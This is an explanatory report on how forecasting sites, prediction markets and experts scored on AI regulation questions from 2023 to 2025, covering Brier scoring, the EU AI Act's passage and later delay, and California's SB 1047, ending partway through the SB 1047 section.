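# How forecasters fared on AI regulation and governance questions, 2023 to 2025

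## What was forecast, where, and how a forecast is scored

AI policy forecasting means estimating, usually as a percentage, how likely a government is to take a particular action on artificial intelligence by a stated date. Government action here means laws, binding rules, executive orders, new public bodies and signed international commitments concerning AI. Between 2023 and 2025, people made these forecasts on public forecasting sites, on betting markets and in workshops of invited experts. They estimated whether the European Union would adopt its AI Act, a general law on AI systems, whether California would enact SB 1047, a bill on the safety duties of developers of the largest models, and whether the US Congress would pass any AI legislation at all. Most of these questions now have answers, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened and see whether forecasters expected too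 much government action or too little.

Interest in AI regulation grew quickly in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, and more than 25,000 people signed it within five weeks. Senior White House officials met AI leaders to discuss the risks. Metaculus, a forecasting site, cited both events as signs of a new urgency when it introduced its work on AI policy. Legislators then introduced bills that became the basis for forecasting questions. Bills suit forecasters because they come with calendars and votes, and anyone can check afterwards whether a governor signed.

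### Who made the forecasts

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and enter a probability, and nobody stakes money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, its forecasters compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, medals and cash prizes in tournaments, and many simply enjoy being right. The site combines their forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median (the middle answer when all are sorted) that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus hides this figure when a question opens so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest. Administrators later decide the outcome, or "resolution", using criteria written in advance. They can also declare a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if its wording does not fit events. Such questions are not scored and are left out of the record. These exclusions matter for AI policy because a law can easily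 meet only some of a question's terms.

Good Judgment Open works similarly. It grew out of a research project that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded to improve geopolitical forecasts. PollyVote's *Crowd forecasting* lists points and leaderboard rank as the rewards. More than 100,000 people use the site, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, and the best of them can qualify for the company's professional panel of nearly 200 "Superforecasters", people with unusually strong records. *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* classes both sites as "prediction polls", in which participants state a probability directly and the operator takes a simple average or one weighted, usually by past performance.

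The RAND Forecasting Initiative began as Foretell at Georgetown University. In 2022 a University of Maryland laboratory and the software firm Cultivate Labs launched its successor, INFER, with seed money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. RAND, the policy research institute, took over in 2024. RAND analysts forecast alongside outside volunteers, who could win money in occasional challenges. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), 50 top performers were in a "Pro" programme that paid a monthly stipend. RAND has since closed the site, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive preserves 298 scored questions and shows how the crowd's forecast on each changed over time. It is one of the better places to find out what people believed on a given day.

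The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd forecast started as a plain mean, with a plan to give more weight later to people with good records, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The choice between mean and median can itself shift the crowd forecast. If nine people give a bill a 2% chance and one gives it 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 7.8%. On questions where most forecasters think action very unlikely, a site that uses means will therefore tend to post higher numbers than one that uses medians, even if both have the same users.

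Prediction markets use a price instead of an average. Manifold's traders bet with "mana", play money that they can't convert to cash. New users get 1,000 mana free, and anyone may write a question. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, a market's creator normally resolves it using their own judgment, though moderators overturn rulings in exceptional cases. Traders buy shares that pay one mana if they turn out right, so a price of 0.52 mana implies a probability of 52%. They trade first against each other's standing orders and then against an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, even when hardly anyone has traded. In a market with little mana, one large bet can move the probability a long way.

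Polymarket's traders use real money to buy and sell shares priced between zero and one dollar. The headline percentage is the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so offers of 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%, even if no one has traded at that price. When the offers are more than ten cents apart, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead, which may be days old on a question with little trading.

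Kalshi also takes real money, and it is a licensed exchange under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Kalshi's *How are prediction markets regulated?* describes identity checks on every trader and a duty to publish prices and volumes daily. Customers buy "yes" or "no" contracts, and each winning contract pays a dollar. Old prices are easier to reconstruct on Kalshi than on Polymarket because Kalshi also publishes past bids and offers, while Polymarket's public records contain only completed trades.

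Traders can make money by correcting a wrong price, but the incentive is weak when the price is near 0% or 100%. If "yes" shares on a bill's passage trade at 4 cents and a trader is certain the bill will fail, a "no" share costs 96 cents and pays a dollar, perhaps a year later. Few traders will bother for a 4-cent gain, so long shots can stay priced a few points too high, and many AI policy questions are long shots.

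In expert workshops, a small invited group makes the forecasts. In AI Pathways, a two-day exercise that Metaculus organised with the Future of Life Institute, Metaculus' Pro Forecasters worked with subject experts. The organisers drew up four possible states of the world in 2030, and the group combined such scenarios with probabilities to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. RAND's older Delphi method surveys chosen experts in several rounds for their estimates and reasons, and *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* notes that it puts less emphasis on measuring and rewarding individual accuracy. Experts stand to gain mostly influence over policy from such exercises, so the results call for some care, especially those of AI Pathways, because one of its two organisers was itself arguing for a pause.

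### The Brier score and the signed error

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If *f* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the score is (*f* − *o*)². A forecast of 75% on a bill that passes scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625, and the same forecast on a bill that fails scores 0.5625. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows.

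The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule under which a forecaster's score equals the probability they gave to the right answer, so higher is better. Someone who knows that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six would then average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming 5%. The expected Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *f* is the forecast and *p* is the true chance of the event, and it is lowest when *f* equals *p*. The second term does not depend on the forecast. Even perfect judgment therefore earns 0.25 on average on a bill with an even chance of passing, so a bad score may reflect hard questions.

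Many publications use a second version of the scale, which adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no". On a yes/no question this doubles every score, so the range becomes 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast gets 0.5. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) uses this version, and its example gives the 75% forecast above a score of 0.125. Confusing the two scales is an easy and serious mistake, because 0.2 is only slightly better than what a 50% forecast gets on the first scale but is very good on the second. After an adjustment for question difficulty, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reports 0.086 for superforecasters on the scale to 1, equivalent to 0.172 on the scale to 2. Scores without a label below are on the scale to 1.

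Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule to calculate its points, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than Brier scores do. The points can't be compared directly with Brier scores, but the Community Prediction is a probability, so anyone can compute a Brier score from it.

Good Judgment Open and the RAND site rank people by a *relative* Brier score. For each day a person has a forecast standing, the software subtracts the median Brier score of everyone forecasting that day from that person's score. It adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. The result ranges from −2 to 2, and a score below zero is better than the typical participant's. Schuler and colleagues found a flaw in this method: someone who is wrong early gets a worse score than someone who is equally wrong late, even though the later forecaster had more information. More basically,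 the relative score can't show how accurate a whole crowd was, because if everyone gives an 80% chance to a bill that fails, everyone's relative score is zero.

None of these scores shows whether forecasts were too high or too low. The signed error, which is *f* − *o* without the squaring, does. It is positive when the forecast was above the outcome and negative when it was below. If 1 stands for "the government acted", a positive average over many questions means over-prediction, because forecasters gave government action a higher average probability than the share of questions on which it happened. A negative average means under-prediction.

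Here are two made-up forecasters on three made-up questions.

| Invented question | Outcome | A's forecast | Squared gap | Signed error | B's forecast | Squared gap | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes an AI bill by December | No | 30% | 0.0900 | +0.30 | 5% | 0.0025 | +0.05 |
| A ministry opens an AI safety institute by June | Yes | 90% | 0.0100 | −0.10 | 60% | 0.1600 | −0.40 |
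| A governor signs an AI bill by October | No | 25% | 0.0625 | +0.25 | 5% | 0.0025 | +0.05 |
| **Average** | | | **0.054** | **+0.15** | | **0.055** | **−0.10** |

A and B have excellent and practically equal Brier scores. But A's probabilities add up to 1.45 expected government actions and B's to 0.70, and there was one, so A overestimated government action overall and B underestimated it.

Three questions are far too few to prove a habit, however. Even if A's probabilities were exactly right, this pattern of outcomes, and so the same "lean", would occur about 47% of the time (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75). More questions help only if they are reasonably independent. Forecasts on five questions about one bill tend to be right or wrong together, so Metaculus sometimes gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments.

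### When to take the reading

A forecast changes while a question is open, so its score depends on when it is measured. For example, suppose a hypothetical question stays open for 100 days and resolves "no". The crowd's forecast is 60% for the first 40 days, 30% for the next 50, and 2% for the last 10, after the legislature has adjourned.

| Moment of scoring | Probability | Brier score | Signed error |
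|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 60% | 0.36 | +0.60 |
| Midpoint | 30% | 0.09 | +0.30 |
| Average over all 100 days | – | 0.19 | +0.39 |
| Final | 2% | 0.0004 | +0.02 |

The same record can make this crowd look badly wrong or nearly perfect, depending on which of its forecasts are scored. Final forecasts make everyone look good, because by then the answer has often been in the newspapers. Opening forecasts are the hardest test of foresight, but they may come from only a handful of people. Metaculus averages scores over time, so a forecast left standing for ten days counts ten times as much as one left for a day. It also computes "spot" scores at a single moment, normally when it first reveals the Community Prediction. Earlier forecasts are usually more useful for policy, because a company or ministry preparing for a law needs the probability months ahead.

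Averaging scores over time can distort them when a question resolves early. A question about whether a law will pass before 2030 can resolve "yes" on any day before then, but it can resolve "no" only when 2030 arrives. If a site averaged scores only over the days up to resolution, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore divides by the full scheduled period and counts the days after an early "yes" as zeros. A plain average calculated from old price charts has the same distortion if it stops on the day the law passes.

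A forecast with a deadline also combines a belief about whether something will happen with a belief about when. If a forecaster gives a law an 80% chance of passing by 31 December and it passes on 20 January, the record shows only a "no" and a signed error of +0.80, even though the forecaster was wrong only about the date. Many such errors might mean that forecasters overestimated how willing governments were to regulate, or just how quickly they would do it. Questions of the form "when will this happen?" separate the two beliefs better, because forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates and can leave some of it beyond the end of the range. Without such a question, one can check whether the event happened soon after the deadline.

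Probabilities also change as a deadline approaches, even without any news. If a bill has a steady 5% chance of passing each month, its chance over the next twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With three months left, it is 14%. A forecaster can therefore go from 46% to 14% without changing their view of the bill's monthly chance. In real legislatures the monthly chance is less steady, because most of the activity happens in a few weeks at the end of a session, but two forecasts are still comparable only if roughly the same amount of time remained.

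The wording of the criteria can matter as much as the date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the US federal government would enact legislation before 1 January 2026 that substantively regulates AI systems or their development, or authorises such regulation. According to the question's background notes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing non-consensual AI-generated intimate images, did not directly regulate AI systems. Another site could reasonably have counted the Act and resolved its own question as "yes".

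### Saved copies of market pages

Much of the evidence on past prices comes from saved copies of web pages, and the date on a copy is not necessarily the date of the price. For example, a copy of Manifold's play-money market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* dated 13 October 2025 shows the market open at 52%. But LegiScan's bill-tracking page *CA SB53* (2025) lists California's frontier-model law as enacted on 29 September, and a later copy of the Manifold page shows that the market resolved to "yes" on 4 October. The 52% price must therefore be older than the date on the copy. Anyone who relied on that date would wrongly conclude that traders had not noticed the law two weeks after its enactment.

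The price on the 13 October copy of Manifold's page was at least a month out of date. The page showed 52% and a trading volume of 1,307 mana, both identical to the figures in a copy from 13 September. By the time of the later copy, the volume had reached about 5,700 mana, so scoring the 52% as a final forecast would leave out more than three-quarters of the trading.

Earlier copies of the Manifold page show how little trading was behind the probability. It was 51% in January, on a volume of 1,097 mana, and 47% in June, on 1,207. The price movement from January to September came from about 200 mana of trading, a fifth of what every new user gets for free.

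A dated comment, the site's trade log or a news report from the day shows when a price was current much better than the date of the copy does. Without one of those, we know only that the 52% dates from 13 September or earlier.

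## The EU AI Act: passage, timing and later delay

The EU passed its AI Act in a series of public steps that forecasters could predict dates for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each had to settle on a position. Their negotiators then met the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text, which both institutions had to approve. Lawyers and translators had to finish the text before the EU could publish it in the Official Journal, where EU laws appear before they take effect.

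| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its negotiating mandate | 14 June 2023 | – |
| Negotiators reach a political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 177 |
| Parliament votes for the agreed text | 13 March 2024 | 96 |
| The Council adopts it | 21 May 2024 | 69 |
| The Official Journal publishes it | 12 July 2024 | 52 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |

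"Passing" the Act could mean Parliament's vote, the Council's vote or publication. The earliest and latest of these were four months apart, so whether a forecast was right can depend on which one it meant. GZERO Media used the first meaning when it reported that Parliament had passed the Act on 13 March, before the Council had voted.

In December 2021, Metaculus asked when the Act would pass. The crowd's final median date was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Council's vote and 43 days before publication. Either error is small for a law that took more than three years. But the final median doesn't show where the forecast stood in 2022 and 2023, before anyone knew whether the negotiators would agree.

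### Parliament's mandate, June 2023

Metaculus forecasters were too cautious about the first formal step. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened on 3 June and covered endorsement before 16 June. The 33 forecasters put the probability at 62%. Parliament endorsed the mandate on 14 June with support that CSET (2023), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described as overwhelming. The forecast's Brier score is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144 and its signed error is −0.38.

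The 62% was close to the crowd's average forecast over the life of the question. Metaculus gave the crowd a "baseline" score of 36.6, on a logarithmic scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of *p* for something that happens scores 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), so a constant forecast of about 64% would have scored 36.6. The true average may have been a few points higher, because Metaculus scores any days left after an early "yes" as zero.

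Forecasters may have doubted the timetable more than the result. The deadline fell two days after the vote, so postponing the vote by even a week would have made the answer "no". If so, they underestimated how likely Parliament was to vote on time, rather than how likely it was to approve the law.

### Foundation models and the November dispute

The Commission drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed, and much of the later argument was about foundation models, the broadly capable models that companies adapt for many purposes. Haber wrote in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT almost derailed the law. On 10 October 2023 Metaculus opened *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* (2023), a question on whether the final Act would regulate such models. It drew 92 forecasters and resolved to "yes" on 12 July 2024, with the crowd at 99%.

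That 99% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001 but almost no value as evidence, because the negotiators had announced seven months earlier that the Act would cover these models. Averaging the score over the question's life would hardly help, since 217 of the 276 days it was open came after the political agreement. If the crowd had been at only 60% until the agreement and at 97% afterwards, its average Brier score would still have been 0.035, which looks excellent. Metaculus' spot score also misses the difficult period. It uses the forecast from a single moment, which the site set at 13 October, about four weeks before the dispute broke out. Only the crowd's forecasts from November and early December 2023 could show how it judged the risk from the dispute.

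Kai Zenner, who was closely involved in the negotiations, gave the best numerical forecast from that autumn. He ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and advised him on digital policy. At a conference in Boston around the start of November, Zenner put the chance that the Act would pass before the June 2024 European elections at 50-50, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2023). If the talks ran past the elections, he expected a delay until early 2025.

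Zenner mostly cited the amount of work left. More than 100 lines of text were still open, the institutions disagreed about how much enforcement power to centralise in Brussels, and negotiators had "parked" a series of smaller points. The next trilogue was on 6 December. If the negotiators failed to agree then, he thought, there would be too little time for translation and legal checks before Parliament's last votes.

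Zenner didn't count foundation models among the main obstacles. He told the audience that the negotiators had agreed on a "two-tiered approach" to them, with very basic obligations. A week or so later, Germany, France and Italy objected to regulating these models at all. His 50-50 estimate therefore predates the crisis, and someone who agreed with it at the start of the month should probably have gone below 50% by the middle.

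Commentators became more pessimistic but rarely gave probabilities. On 16 November CSET relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that the dispute could put the entire package in jeopardy. On 27 November Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, wrote that the Act was faltering in its final stage. These warnings can't be scored, because "jeopardy" and "serious doubt" could each mean a 20% or a 70% chance of failure.

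Publyon, a public affairs consultancy, saw little chance of a final agreement at the December trilogue and expected negotiations to continue under the Belgian presidency of the Council, which began in January 2024. This forecast proved wrong when the negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The agreement covered general-purpose AI models, the term that had by then largely replaced "foundation models". It imposed transparency duties on providers of all such models and further duties on those whose models posed "systemic risk", which the text presumed of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

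Zenner had roughly described how this could happen, with negotiators settling the main political points and leaving the technical details for a few hurried weeks up to early February, at the cost of "some flaws" in the law. He gave this route at most an even chance, but negotiators did take it. Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted* later reported that the December agreement had left many provisions open and that officials held several technical meetings in January to settle them.

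If we count the Council's adoption of the Act on 21 May as its passage, Zenner's forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and a signed error of −0.50. If he meant publication, which came a month after the elections, the signed error would be +0.50 and the Brier score would still be 0.25. We can therefore use the estimate as evidence of the mood among negotiators, but not to judge Zenner's skill.

After the agreement, two law firms made forecasts that turned out well, though neither gave numerical probabilities. Pinsent Masons thought adoption in spring 2024 was likely even though France and Germany were still seeking changes. It argued that Parliament and the Council agreed on the vast majority of the text and that EU leaders wanted to claim the world's first AI law before the elections. Bird & Bird expected Parliament to vote in April and the Council to follow before June. It was right that the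 Act would pass before the elections, but Parliament voted slightly earlier than it expected, on 13 March.

### Publication before 25 May 2024

Once the negotiators had agreed, the main uncertainty was how long the formalities would take. On 22 December 2023, Good Judgment Open opened a question on whether the Act would appear in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024 (*Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published*, 2023). It didn't, and the crowd's final forecast was a respectable 16%, for a Brier score of 0.026 and a signed error of +0.16.

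The final forecast doesn't show what people believed for most of the five months, but the leaderboard gives some indication. Good Judgment Open ranks participants by relative Brier score, which compares each of them with the median participant. The best participant scored −0.977924 on a scale that stops at −2, and a lead that large is possible only if the median participant did very badly.

The calculation below uses Schuler and colleagues' formula for the "Accuracy Score", on the assumption that this is the same measure as the relative Brier score.

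1. The site uses the Brier scale that runs to 2. If someone gives "yes" a probability *p* and the answer is "no", the day's score is *p*² + *p*² = 2*p*².
2. The best participant's relative score of −0.978 means that they beat the median score by an average of 0.978 a day, counting any day without a forecast as a difference of zero.
3. The best participant's own scores cannot be lower than 0. So the median score, averaged over the life of the question, must have been at least 0.978 out of 2.
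4. If *m* is the median forecast of "yes" on a given day, then 2*m*² averaged at least 0.978, and *m*² averaged at least 0.489.
5. The square root of 0.489 is 0.699. A median that never moved would have had to be at least 70%.

The typical participant's forecast therefore averaged about 70% for something that did not happen. This is a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to the days when the forecast was high. The plain average could have been lower, because the median moved. At the extreme, a median of 100% for just under half the time and 0% for the rest would give a plain average of 49%. A more plausible path that also fits the calculation is a median of 90% until late March and 16% from then on, which gives a plain average of 60%.

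The bound assumes that the leader had a perfect score. An imperfect score or a late start would imply a higher median. For example, if the leader had joined after a fifth of the period, the median on the remaining days would have had to be at least 78%, again as a root mean square.

But the real figure is probably not far above the minimum. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay by a Good Judgment Open user, observes that the best performers on a single question are invariably overconfident people who forecast 0% or 100% on the day it opened and got lucky. Such a participant's own error would have been almost zero.

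The median forecast's Brier score averaged at least 0.489 on the 0-to-1 scale used for the other scores here, nearly twice the 0.25 that answering 50% every day would have scored. Its signed error averaged at least +0.49.

Some of the error may have come from forecasts that people neglected to update. The site carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, so a person who entered 90% at Christmas and never returned still counted as 90% in May. Only 40 people forecast on the question, compared with an average of 156 on the site's older questions, and they made 196 forecasts, or about five each. A few people saw the delay coming. The next four on the leaderboard scored between −0.955 and −0.759.

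To meet the deadline, the EU had to publish the AI Act within 168 days of the political agreement, but it took 217. The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two large technology laws from 2022, had taken 202 and 187 days. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had taken only 141 days after an agreement in December 2015. Three cases make a weak base rate, and the coming elections gave Parliament a reason to hurry, but these cases still suggested that the probability of meeting the deadline was well below 70%.

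Forecasters may have confused the political deadline for passing the Act with the administrative one for publishing it. The elections put pressure on Parliament and then the Council to vote, and both did so in time, but there was much less pressure to publish the Act quickly. For the question to resolve "yes", the Act had to be published within three days of the Council's vote on 21 May, but publication took 52 days.

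| Forecast | Made | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament endorses its mandate before 16 June 2023 (Metaculus) | June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.144 | −0.38 |
| The Act passes before the June 2024 elections (Zenner) | About 1 November 2023 | 50% | Yes | 0.250 | −0.50 |
| The Act regulates foundation models (Metaculus) | July 2024, final | 99% | Yes | 0.000 | −0.01 |
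| Publication before 25 May 2024 (Good Judgment Open) | May 2024, final | 16% | No | 0.026 | +0.16 |
| The same, median participant | Whole period | About 70% (root mean square) | No | At least 0.489 | At least +0.49 |

The one forecast that was too high was about speed: Good Judgment Open's users correctly expected the Act to reach the Official Journal, but it did so seven weeks later than they predicted. The forecasts that were too low were about steps that some people feared would not happen in time but that happened on schedule. None of these forecasters confidently expected a law that never arrived, which is the kind of error that would show them overestimating the EU's willingness to regulate.

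### The Code of Practice

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) lists the original dates. Bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I.

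Some traders seem to have overlooked this timetable. A September 2024 copy of Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency* shows a related market at 20% on whether all member states would have implemented the Act by the end of that year. No obligation applied until February 2025, so the answer was "no" on any practical reading. A lawyer could still have argued for "yes", because an EU regulation is binding in every member state from the day it enters into force. In the same copy, the market on a new EU agency to oversee the Act stood at 32%, after only 75 mana of trading. By then the EU had created an AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency, though a lenient market creator might have counted it.

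For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright and safety that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signatories will have a streamlined way to show compliance. Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts, which were a source of short-range questions for forecasters.

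The surviving forecasts on the drafts are hard to use. Manifold's *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act Codes* shows 99% on its earliest answer, before 15 March 2025, and the Commission published the draft on 11 March. But the market resolved on 14 May, two months after publication, so by then the 99% was no longer a forecast. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission’s AI Office publish a revised draft* drew 114 forecasters and resolved to "no", but their forecast can't be scored either without a dated probability.

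The final Code was due by May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Caroli and Uuk (2025), who give the May deadline in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, blame the delay partly on criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Anyone who trusted the official schedule would have made the same kind of mistake as the Good Judgment Open crowd a year earlier, by a similar margin.

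Kroet (2025), in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, reported on the day the Code was published that both the number and the names of the signatories were unclear. A week before the duties applied, Euronews (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign and had criticised the rules for stifling innovation. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had signed. The coverage before that date gave no odds on whether any of these companies would sign. Accurate odds would have helped a smaller developer decide whether to sign, since developers outside the Code could expect closer scrutiny.

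Traders on Manifold's *Will the US Government issue a statement criticising the Code of Practice* put the chance of a statement in 2025 at 69%. Bertuzzi reported on 1 August that the US administration had already criticised the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. Yet a Manifold page saved in October still listed the market at 67%. Either traders doubted that the criticism met the market's criteria, or hardly anyone was still trading. The market doesn't belong in a count of regulatory action, because it concerned a government's objection to regulation.

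Two later questions concern enforcement. In November 2025 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the Commission would designate at least one general-purpose model as having systemic risk by the end of the year, according to Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025). The question was open for a single day, and its 85 forecasters included automated programs. The 35% forecast would score 0.123 if the answer was "no" and 0.423 if "yes".

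The other is a market on whether European authorities will publicly announce formal enforcement in 2026 against a provider of a systemic-risk model. Manifold had it at 63% in May 2026, with 227 mana traded. A formal request for information would count as a "yes", so even a high probability would not mean traders expected fines.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The largest change to the Act's timetable concerned high-risk systems. In June 2025 Inside Global Tech reported that EU lawmakers were considering a delay. Caroli and Uuk recount that on 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies signed a letter asking the EU to "stop the clock". The Commission resisted at first. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that its representatives promised that summer to keep to the timeline.

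No forecasting site or market appears to have published odds on a delay before the Commission proposed one. The closest thing to a forecast came from the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor (2025), which wrote on 29 July 2025 that internal and American pressure would "likely" force the EU to delay or amend the Act. This proved right, and Stratfor wrote it while the Commission was still denying that there would be a delay. Any probability above 50% would have scored better than a coin flip, but the forecast was easy to satisfy because it had no deadline and a small amendment would have counted as much as a long postponement.

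Bertuzzi (2025) was more careful, writing in a 6 August comment for the regulatory news service MLex that a decision on the high-risk rules would come no earlier than September. That also proved correct, as the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would move the deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

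Lobbying was only part of the cause. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, cites delays in appointing national authorities and in producing the technical standards that companies would need for compliance. According to IAPP, two European standards bodies missed an autumn 2025 deadline and were then aiming for the end of 2026, months after the rules were supposed to apply. A forecaster who followed the work on technical standards could therefore have seen the problem without knowing anything about the politics.

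The proposal created a new forecasting problem, because the original rules would apply as written unless the delay became law before 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council broadly agreed on the new dates, but the supposedly final trilogue, on 28 April 2026, ended without a deal. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported that many people wondered whether enough time remained, and discussed whether companies should resume planning for August.

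The negotiators reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June (Angene, *The Digital AI Omnibus*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). The EU published the new regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). Publication came 25 days after the Council's vote, less than half the time it had taken for the original Act.

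These very few cases suggest that EU institutions are more likely to meet a deadline when missing it would have immediate consequences. They met the deadlines set by the 2024 elections and by the start of the high-risk rules in August 2026. They were late with the Code of Practice and the technical standards, where missing the date meant embarrassment and more work. Good Judgment Open's deadline of 25 May 2024 had no consequences for the EU. Forecasters who were pessimistic about the deadlines with immediate consequences did badly both times, and those who were optimistic about the others also did badly.

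How to score the delay depends on the question. The Digital Omnibus is a law about AI, so someone who expected it to pass correctly predicted government action in a literal sense, but its main effect here was to postpone regulation. To test whether governments regulate as much as people expect, it is better to ask whether the Annex III rules would apply on 2 August 2026. The answer is "no", so a company that had been 90% sure of that date would have a signed error of +0.90.

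AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Annex III rules and puts those for Annex I in 2028. If the rules apply then, forecasts based on the original calendar will have been wrong only about timing, by 16 months for Annex III. If the EU postpones the rules again or repeals them, those forecasts will start to look wrong about whether the EU would impose the rules at all.

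## California's SB 1047 and the governor's veto

At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature, and he vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the EU questions were about when something would happen, but the deadline for SB 1047 was fixed and close, so forecasters mainly had to judge what Newsom wanted.

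### The bill and its path through the legislature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported it, explains in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the final version covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, and versions of them modified at a cost of at least $10 million. Training also had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

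The bill would have required developers of these models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

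| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9–1 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes an amended bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | – |

LegiScan's *Votes* lists the votes up to July. Published counts of the last two votes differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9 in the Assembly on the day of the vote, while *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, gives 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. Both Assembly counts are below 54, the two-thirds majority needed in the 80-seat chamber to override a veto, so forecasters could treat Newsom's decision as final.

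Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the bill had become milder in most respects. In August the legislature dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with a simpler statement of compliance, but it also moved the first outside audits up from 2028 to 2026. The AI company Anthropic had asked for six major changes and, by Zvi's count in *AI #78*, got three in full and two in large part.

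Zvi thought these amendments made the bill more likely to pass. They won over some critics in the technology world, but not the ones who probably mattered most to Newsom. On 15 August, eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill, an unusual step according to a news report preserved on the Longterm Wiki. Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, another senior California Democrat, acknowledged that the amended version was considerably better but still said it should not pass.

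### Forecasts before Newsom spoke

Dated probabilities from the bill's first six months are scarce. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have resolved to "yes" for any substantively similar version, and Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* covered enactment before 1 October. Both resolved to "no".

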